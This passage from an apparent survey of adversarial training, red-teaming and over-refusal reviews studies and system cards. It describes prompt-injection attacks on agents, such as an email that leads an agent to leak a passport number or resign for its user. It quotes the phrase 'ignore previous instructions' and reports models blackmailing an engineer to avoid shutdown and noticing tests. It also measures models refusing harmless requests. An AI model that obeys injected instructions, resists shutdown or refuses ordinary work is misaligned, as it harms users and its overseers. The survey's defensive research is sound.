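At step 50, the fixed prompts never succeeded, but only because the model refused to do anything. It refused every safe request in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary prompts. As it became useful again, attacks began to work, and testing with the fixed prompts missed most of the loss of robustness.

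Latent training gives a better result on some tests. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, altered the embeddings and also the activations at four layers spread through the network, on the theory that deeper layers represent more abstract features than individual words. Before training, the most successful of six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B worked 48.8% of the time. Afterwards, none worked more than 6.8% of the time. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took 9 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2.

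Two papers from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks further. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* presents a lighter form of latent training, so far tested on classifiers rather than models that write answers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds a penalty on the embeddings and reports better utility at the same robustness. However, varying the penalty's strength from 0 to 1 made little difference, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

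### Reweighting the altered examples

Adversarial training averages over examples, so it can neglect a few requests that remain easy to attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting a KL ball around the altered examples. Its method, WARDEN, searches for the worst change to each example, then gives more weight to the examples with the highest resulting loss. This combines the two families of ambiguity set, one that moves examples and one that reweights them.

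On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with no loss of average utility. A KL radius of about 0.1 worked best. Larger radii made the model less robust, probably because a few examples received most of the weight. Wide divergence balls cause the same pessimism in other settings.

The gain sometimes came with a loss of helpfulness. On Zephyr-7B, attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The model may seem more robust partly because it refuses more often. The tests used only 40 harmful behaviours, so small differences between methods mean little.

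### Protection outside the permitted changes

Adversarial training protects against the changes it permits, just as DRO protects against the shifts in its ambiguity set. It may also protect against other changes, but only a test can show whether it does. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, using natural-sounding prompts that a separate model had generated to fit harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful behaviours for which attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. "Any attack" counts a behaviour if at least one of five kinds of attack succeeded.

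| Training | Text search | Natural prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Continuous (CAT) | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Latent | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Text and continuous (MixAT) | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Wider prompts only | 20 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Wider prompts and continuous (DAT) | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

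Continuous and latent training nearly stopped the text search but gave little protection against natural prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two errors. Training can fail to find the worst change around a training prompt, which a good search fixes. The training prompts can also cover too little of what people might write, which no search close to those prompts can fix. Their method, DAT, trains on a much wider range of generated prompts and also alters the embeddings. In the table, wider prompts alone left the model open to other attacks, which suggests that both parts are necessary.

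DAT's lead on natural prompts is probably overstated, because the same kind of generator wrote both its training prompts and the test prompts, although the harmful behaviours were different. On Llama-3-8B, DAT gave more protection than CAT without refusing more often. On Qwen2.5-14B, the "any attack" figure was 18% with DAT and 93% with CAT, but the DAT model answered fewer XSTest requests (46.4% against 54.4%).

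A later comparison tested DAT on attacks that came from neither its authors nor its generator. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that latent training usually searches for one kind of harmful answer at a time, so the model learns to resist only that kind. Their search finds many directions in the hidden activations at once. The score is higher when the directions have large effects deeper in the network and when those effects differ from each other. For two effects of size 1, the score is 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.4 if they are identical. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 100, and the average covers seven attacks.

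| Training | Average harmfulness | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Latent, one target | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| DAT | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Latent, many directions | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

DAT and single-target latent training barely helped against requests disguised as code, though they did well on average. The more varied search more than halved the harmfulness of the answers. Variety mattered more than quantity. On another model, the 64 most dissimilar directions gave as much protection as all 512. The figures for refusals deserve some caution because Chen and colleagues drew some of their training data from the benchmark that supplied the harmless test requests, though not the same prompts.

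All these models are small by 2026 standards, but the same pattern appears in models that score text instead of writing it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training against swapped words or altered embeddings did not reliably protect search and reward models against inserted passages, and stronger training sometimes made them more vulnerable. For reward models, training on inserted passages protected better against swapped words than training on altered embeddings did. None of this required giving up performance on ordinary inputs, so training on a different kind of change may be the way to widen protection with the least loss of performance.

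## Red-team-driven fine-tuning: does fixing found failures fix the rest?

The searches used in adversarial training alter an input within limits that someone has written down. A red team has no such limits. It consists of people or models told to make a system fail in any way they can, and developers then train the system on what the team finds. One round has four steps:

1. **Search.** The red team tries prompts against the current model.
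2. **Judge.** A person or another model decides which answers count as failures.
3. **Train.** Developers produce a better answer to each of those prompts, or reward the model for finding one, and train on the results together with ordinary data.
4. **Test again.** The red team attacks the new model, and its finds start the next round.

Let $P$ be the ordinary training data and $R_\theta$ the distribution of prompts that the red team finds against the current model $\theta$. The training step then looks for new parameters $\theta'$ that minimize

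$$(1-\lambda)\, L(\theta', P) + \lambda\, L(\theta', R_\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the weight that goes to the finds. The red team acts as the opponent in DRO, and its ambiguity set is everything it could have come up with. That depends on its skills, languages, tools, time and instructions. Nobody writes the set down, so it is hard to tell whether it includes a given kind of prompt.

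Reweighting does nothing for kinds of input that have no examples, and a red team that writes only in English likewise gives no weight to failures in Welsh. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of adversarial prompts in either language, and training on the failures found in English cuts the English rate to 1%. The red team will report 1%. The Welsh rate could be between 1% and 10%, or higher, and more English tests won't measure it.

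The model may also fit the failures that red-teamers found without learning the rule behind them, much as networks memorized the rare birds in Waterbirds. If every malicious email in the training data contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a model can reach the same training loss whether it learns to reject that phrase or to reject instructions from strangers. Testing it on more emails from the same source would not reveal which it had learned.

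### Injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran an early experiment of this kind on a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would do its job well without even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any proposed sentence in which a character seemed to be injured. They counted a failure whenever the classifier let an injury through.

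The classifier was attacked in three ways and retrained after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Every version of the classifier trained on the same total number of snippets, so the later ones did not benefit from more data.

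The table shows how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure.

| | Original classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training therefore roughly doubled the effort an attack required, but it didn't make attacks impossible. The attacks contractors found against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had evidently been there from the start and earlier searches had missed them.

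The results also depended on who was searching. Against the more robust classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied someone had died earlier. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant injuries, partly because they tried different tricks. The doubling measures how much harder the task became for those contractors.

On ordinary stories, the training made no visible difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a random test set. They missed so few mostly because their thresholds were very strict, which also made them reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. These rejections did little harm here because the language model could propose another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A system that has to answer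 a particular question would be less able to use such a strict threshold.

### Instructions hidden in documents

By 2025, developers were using similar rounds to protect agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that an agent might read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their latest email, and the email might contain an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

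*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. The team generated varied conversations involving many tools, then searched automatically for hidden instructions that worked. To get a good answer to each successful attack, they added a warning to the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information. They kept the answers in which the model carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's, then trained Gemini on those answers with the warning removed from the prompt.

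They then tested the new model on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and succeeded 18% of the time on the new one. But the results were much worse when the team reran the searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The figures below give the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that extracted a passport number. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens.

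| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The DeepMind team point out that they would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness without the second search. The old attacks tested whether training had fixed known failures, and it had fixed most of them.

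The table also contains evidence that the training carried over to a new tool. Averaged over the three searches, the attack success rate fell by 47 points for both email and the calendar. On the calendar, though, the drop varied widely between searches. Random strings stopped working altogether, while TAP's success rate fell by only about five points. An attacker would naturally use TAP, so the worst case improved only slightly.

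It is unclear how much of the change came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. The team think Gemini 2.5 was easier to attack in ordinary language because it was better at following instructions. If so, the table understates the effect of the training. Adding the warning back into the prompt lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. However, such a blanket warning could also stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

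### Training the attacker as well

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to find attacks on a browser agent. The model proposes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced. The model can revise the attack several times before submitting it, and reinforcement learning rewards it for success. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to write a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf.

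OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still worked. This resembles group DRO, except that the list of groups grows as the search finds new ones. The company did not expect the process to end, and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacker model together with a varied set of defender models. The attacker earns rewards for making the defenders fail, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting it and finishing their original tasks. Rewarding task completion discourages the defenders from resisting attacks by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email.

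In one test, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases in scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also developed an attack on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then used the attack on the real machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Afterwards, the largest version, Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction comes from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high, when the instruction was hidden in content that the model read through a tool. The direct-attack figure alone therefore understates the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions.

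According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect attacks rose further, from 96.23% to 99.79%, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. In the DeepMind results of the year before, by contrast, the best fresh search still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI's results suggest that repeated rounds with a strong, adapting attacker can nearly eliminate the failures that attacker can find.

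### What the search leaves out

A near-perfect score against GPT-Red measures robustness only to the attacks GPT-Red can produce. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several exchanges and has limited ability to hide instructions in images. OpenAI leaves those attacks to human testers, who can't write them as fast as a model can, so far fewer of them enter training.

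Even within its range, an automated search tends to converge on a few kinds of attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or successful, but not both. For example, if one trick works 90% of the time and ten others work 20% of the time, a search rewarded only for success will keep using the first. Training on the attacks it finds then fixes the model's weakness to that trick but not to the other ten. Beutel and colleagues split the task in two, first generating a wide range of goals for the attacker to pursue.

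Training the attacker and the defender together also makes the attacker look for new tricks, because a trick stops earning rewards once the defender resists it. But the next trick the attacker finds may not be the next one people will find.

New models can also get worse in some areas while their overall scores stay level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on standard safety tests as broadly comparable to its predecessor's. In multi-turn conversations, however, the model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who tracked only the average would have had no reason to red-team the two areas that got worse.

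### Teaching the reasons

The clearest comparison between fixing found failures and fixing the underlying problem comes from Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude and other models sometimes behaved very badly when a fictional scenario gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were conversations without tools. Almost none covered scenarios in which the model acted as an agent, and in those it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave.

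As an obvious first fix, the researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
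| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is a striking failure, given that every training example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. For the third row, the researchers generated the answers with added instructions that led the model to discuss its values, then removed those instructions before training. The behaviour was equally good in both sets, but the new answers also explained the reasons for it.

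But even the versions with reasons did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of problems. Because the model had been trained on cases like those in the test, a low score on the test no longer indicated that it behaved well elsewhere.

The last row uses quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a good cause, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on these data matched the best result on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also misbehaved least on the audit.

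The experiments suggest that the quality of the answers mattered more than the distance between the training data and the test. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this final step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The scenarios in the other rows had no such step, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would work with equally careful answers.

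Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of which covered the test scenarios. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were not useful for the requests, but the model's behaviour as an agent improved slightly faster, perhaps because the training data was now slightly more like the neglected region.

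An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* helps explain why the reasons matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing their intended behavior, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A set of examples can fit more than one rule, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model learned.

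These results come from one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues stress that other scenarios may still cause failures that their tests would not detect.

### Protection against unseen attacks

Several of these experiments also suggest that training fixes more than the failures the red team found. In the Redwood experiment, contractors with the rewriting tool took longer to break each successive classifier, including versions trained only on attacks written or paraphrased without the tool. Attacks made with and without the tool evidently exploited some of the same weaknesses.

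The tests of GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence because they used attackers that had supplied no training data. One of these attackers wrote half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test, which cover biological, violent and cybersecurity requests, and Astra refused at high rates. Other attackers could hold a conversation, study Astra's answers and change their approach. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. GPT-Red is weak at long conversations, so this result suggests that training on one type of attack can help against another that the search rarely produces.

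How well protection carries over to unseen attacks depends on how different they are from the ones used in training. DeepMind tested the same search methods on new tools, and protection against the best of those methods barely carried over. OpenAI tested new attackers, but it built them in-house and they sought the same broad kinds of harm. Anthropic's audit looked for other kinds of misbehaviour, and training on the found cases did not help. Training seems to protect fairly reliably against similar attacks, and against very different ones only if it teaches something more general, but there are too few experiments to say how similar an attack must be.

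### Estimating failures too rare to see

After a few successful rounds, a test may find no failures at all. That does not mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

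So after 10,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

The 3 rises to 6.3 for two failures and 7.8 for three. In the Redwood test, the classifier that missed two injuries among 2,447 has an upper bound of 0.26%, and an intermediate classifier that missed three has a bound of 0.32%. A test of this size can't distinguish such classifiers, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long it took to make them fail.

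The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If 10,000 prompts are 100 attacks reworded 100 times each, the evidence may be closer to that from 100 trials, with a bound of 3%. The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts are about medicine, the bound for medical prompts alone is 3%, and a topic with no prompts has no bound. The bound does not cover attackers either, because they look for the prompts most likely to fail instead of drawing them at random.

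An attacker can also keep trying. At GPT-6 Astra's average failure rate of 0.21% on indirect attacks, 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success, compared with 98% at the earlier rate of 3.77%. Real attempts on one target are not independent, and the average could come from a few scenarios where attacks nearly always work and many where they never do. OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful in its tests with conversational attackers only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

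A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The trials then come from a different distribution than real use, even if the prompts are realistic. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside evidence that the model sometimes notices it is being evaluated.

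In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a given bad behaviour, as well as checking whether it did. They call this the query's elicitation probability, and it can fall between zero and one because a language model can answer the same query in different ways. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will look safe in nearly any test, but it is much more likely to fail than one with a probability of one in a billion. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set.

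Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest probability of any query producing the behaviour is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the trend continues, 10 million queries would include one that produces the behaviour a tenth of the time. A pass-or-fail test of the 10,000 queries would probably have found nothing. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

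The forecast assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the trend will continue beyond the data. Both assumptions are reasonable for ordinary users whose habits change slowly. They are much weaker once someone posts online a phrase that reliably defeats the model's training, because thousands of people may then send a query that would hardly ever have come up by chance.

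## Over-refusal: what safety training on the hardest prompts costs ordinary users

Several of the adversarially trained models resisted attacks partly by refusing harmless requests as well. This failure, called over-refusal, usually affects requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program but contains the words "how to kill".

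Refusing this question protects nobody, which makes over-refusal another form of pessimism.

### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and it depends heavily on which prompts are tested. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that look unsafe, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that widely used models tend to refuse. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the starting model refused 53% of this subset, and latent adversarial training raised the figure to 99%. But a model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with latent adversarial training answered nearly all the harmless requests in their own test. The hard subset overstates how often models refuse ordinary users, while a test of everyday requests can miss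 over-refusal entirely.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted, which makes them hard to compare across studies. Some researchers search the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", while others ask another model to judge them. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used judge models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the same model left about a third of XSTest requests unanswered.

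Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models for over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Here are the results for four of the models on OR-Bench, in per cent.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
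| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |

Qwen does better than Llama on both measures, so safety on these prompts did not require Llama's extra refusals. But OR-Bench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests, so the benchmark does not measure any protection that extra caution gives against disguised attacks.

Over-refusal is also worse on some kinds of prompts than others. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that an answer might seem discriminatory.

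### Training on the prompts a model handles worst

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how much over-refusal comes from training on hard attacks. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and 5,000 adversarial prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and three judge models classified each answer as harmful or not by majority vote. A prompt's hardness is the share of its 64 answers classified as harmful.

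The training target for each prompt was one of the model's own harmless answers. A prompt needed at least one harmful answer to correct and at least one harmless answer to copy. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. It excluded the worst prompts, five for one model and eight for the other, on which all 64 answers were harmful.

The researchers then compared five training sets:

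- **Hardest half:** the harder half of the remaining prompts. For the 8B model, these had drawn a harmful answer at least 9% of the time.
- **Random half:** a random half of the same prompts.
- **Control:** the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.
- **Hardest half, mixed:** the hardest half, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.
- **Random half, mixed:** the random half, alternating with the same harmless prompts.

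The harmless lookalikes are long role-plays and hypothetical scenarios that end in an innocent request. The training target for each was an answer the model gave without refusing. The table gives percentages for both models, with the 8B model first. The control row is the one that matches the unmixed sets in size.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
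|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone stopped nearly all of them, but the 8B model then refused about a third of plain harmless prompts and the 3B model about half. The control training had almost no effect on how often the models refused plain prompts, so the attack data caused the refusals. On the 3B model, the control training cut attack success by eight points, which suggests that some of that model's improvement did not depend on attack data.

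As in Waterbirds, the training data allow a shortcut. Every prompt in the attack data that looks like an attack is also harmful, so a model can learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack. Reweighting cannot correct this because the attack data contain no harmless prompts that look like attacks, but adding the harmless lookalikes supplies those examples.

Mixed training sets only partly correct over-refusal. Even with the best mixture, the 8B model refused 30% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks and the 3B model refused 52%, well above their rates before this training. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixtures have strictly better trade-offs than training on attacks alone, but their figures don't support this. The mixtures reduce refusals of harmless prompts but allow more attacks to succeed, so neither approach is strictly better.

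Without mixing, the hardest half of the prompts and a random half both brought attack success close to zero. In the mixtures, the hardest half lowered attack success by about three points more than the random half on both models, but it raised refusals of harmless lookalikes by 14 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards blanket refusal, while a broader range of attacks teaches it finer distinctions.

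### The price of preventing one attack

A rise in refusals from 4.5% to 14.3% and a drop in attack success from 11.5% to 5.1% look like a fair exchange until one takes into account how rare attacks are. Let $a$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $\Delta s$ the drop in attack success and $\Delta r$ the rise in refusals of harmless prompts. Then

$$\text{extra refusals per success prevented} = \frac{(1-a)\,\Delta r}{a\,\Delta s}.$$

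Suppose that 100 in every million prompts are attacks like those in WildJailbreak, and that the rest are plain harmless prompts. For the 8B model, this gives:

| Training | Successes prevented | Extra refusals | Refusals per success prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest half | 9.4 | 275,000 | 29,000 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 6.4 | 98,000 | 15,000 |
| Random half, mixed | 3.6 | 122,000 | 34,000 |

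Training on the hardest half alone instead of the mixture prevents three more successes but adds 177,000 refusals, or about 59,000 per additional success prevented. As on the frontier for the two-group example, later steps give up more for each gain than early ones. The advantage of the hardest half over the random half does not carry over to the 3B model, where the mixture with the hardest half adds about 8,300 refusals per success prevented, compared with about 6,500 for the mixture with the random half.

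Whether preventing an attack justifies 15,000 refusals depends on what the attack would have achieved. If each refusal takes one minute of a user's time, users lose about 250 hours in total. That loss is well justified if it prevents serious help with a weapon and absurd if it prevents a rude joke, but either counts as one success in the attack success rate.

The assumed attack rate is a guess, and the number of refusals per successful attack prevented is almost inversely proportional to it. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack, training on the hardest half causes about 290 refusals for each successful attack it prevents. If one in a million is, it causes about 2.9 million. A single figure for all traffic also hides large differences between products and subjects. The same training could be worthwhile for a service that attackers target heavily but not for a homework helper.

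The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. On a different set of attacks, WildGuardMix, the success rate for the 8B model was 3.2% before training, 0.3% after training on the hardest half and 2.9% after training on the mixture. At the same attack rate, the hardest half then costs about 95,000 refusals per success prevented and the mixture about 327,000, which reverses their order. (A drop of 0.3 points may be no more than noise, in which case the mixture prevented nothing on this set.)

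Attackers also try again. Suppose the 100 attacks come from five people who each make 20 independent attempts. On average, 4.6 of the five would succeed at least once before training, and 1.7 would after training on the hardest half. The training stops about three people and causes about 97,000 refusals for each person stopped.

### Refusal triggers

Gupta and colleagues took their lookalikes from an existing collection, while *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the harmful training prompts. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after removing the harmful intent. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents yields a trigger about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely.

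The researchers took a version of Llama 3 with its safety training undone and trained it to refuse harmful requests. With a fifth of the weight on the harmful prompts, this training raised the model's refusal rate on the triggers from 4% to 71%. The rate fell as the triggers were reworded to be less like the originals, down to 45% for loose versions such as how to obtain documents safely from an office. Similarly, in a Llama 2 model trained to refuse, the harmless questions it refused had internal representations closer to the triggers than the harmless questions it answered.

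This suggests that training the model to answer the triggers could be a simple remedy. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples of this kind with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The figures are percentages for the Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
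| General requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples work far better than a much larger general set, for the same reason that a few photos of waterbirds on land can help more than thousands of extra photos of landbirds on land. The first row exaggerates the benefit, since refusing 96% of arithmetic problems is extreme and a Qwen model refused only 30%. The last row shows that some safety was lost. When Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples less similar to the triggers, the model answered fewer harmful requests but refused up to 60% of general ones.

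The wording of the training answers may also contribute to over-refusal. A typical safety answer gives a stock refusal and then a reason, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the stock refusal is a significant cause of false refusals. Neither result fully explains the problem. As late as October 2026, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) noted that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless requests.

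### Competing rewards

In reinforcement learning, developers can penalize over-refusal directly. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, rewards the defender for refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, and penalizes the reverse.

This kind of reward applies to the decision but not to the reasoning behind it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that the reasoning of safety-trained models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. In their tests, several open models rarely considered a harmful reading of a prompt, and when they did, their final answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could think through the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt and still answer safely, so it would not have to refuse at the first alarming word.

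On harmful prompts, the SEAR method rewards a response's reasoning and answer separately. The reasoning earns more for exploring harmful content, up to a cap, and the answer earns more for being safe. On harmless prompts, SEAR rewards the whole response for being helpful.

When the rewards were added into one score for the whole response, the answers soon became as safe as they could be, but training then kept making the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Skipping responses whose answers were already safe made the reasoning less harmful than before. Training was stable only when each reward applied to its own part of the text.

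Kim and Kumar summarize safety under attack and willingness to answer ambiguous prompts in one number between 0 and 1. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when the same model was trained only on the safety of the final answer and 0.910 when it was trained on the combined score. The measure is generous because it is a quadratic mean, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.707. The method also has a drawback in products that display the model's reasoning, which may contain information withheld from the answer.

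### Filters around the model

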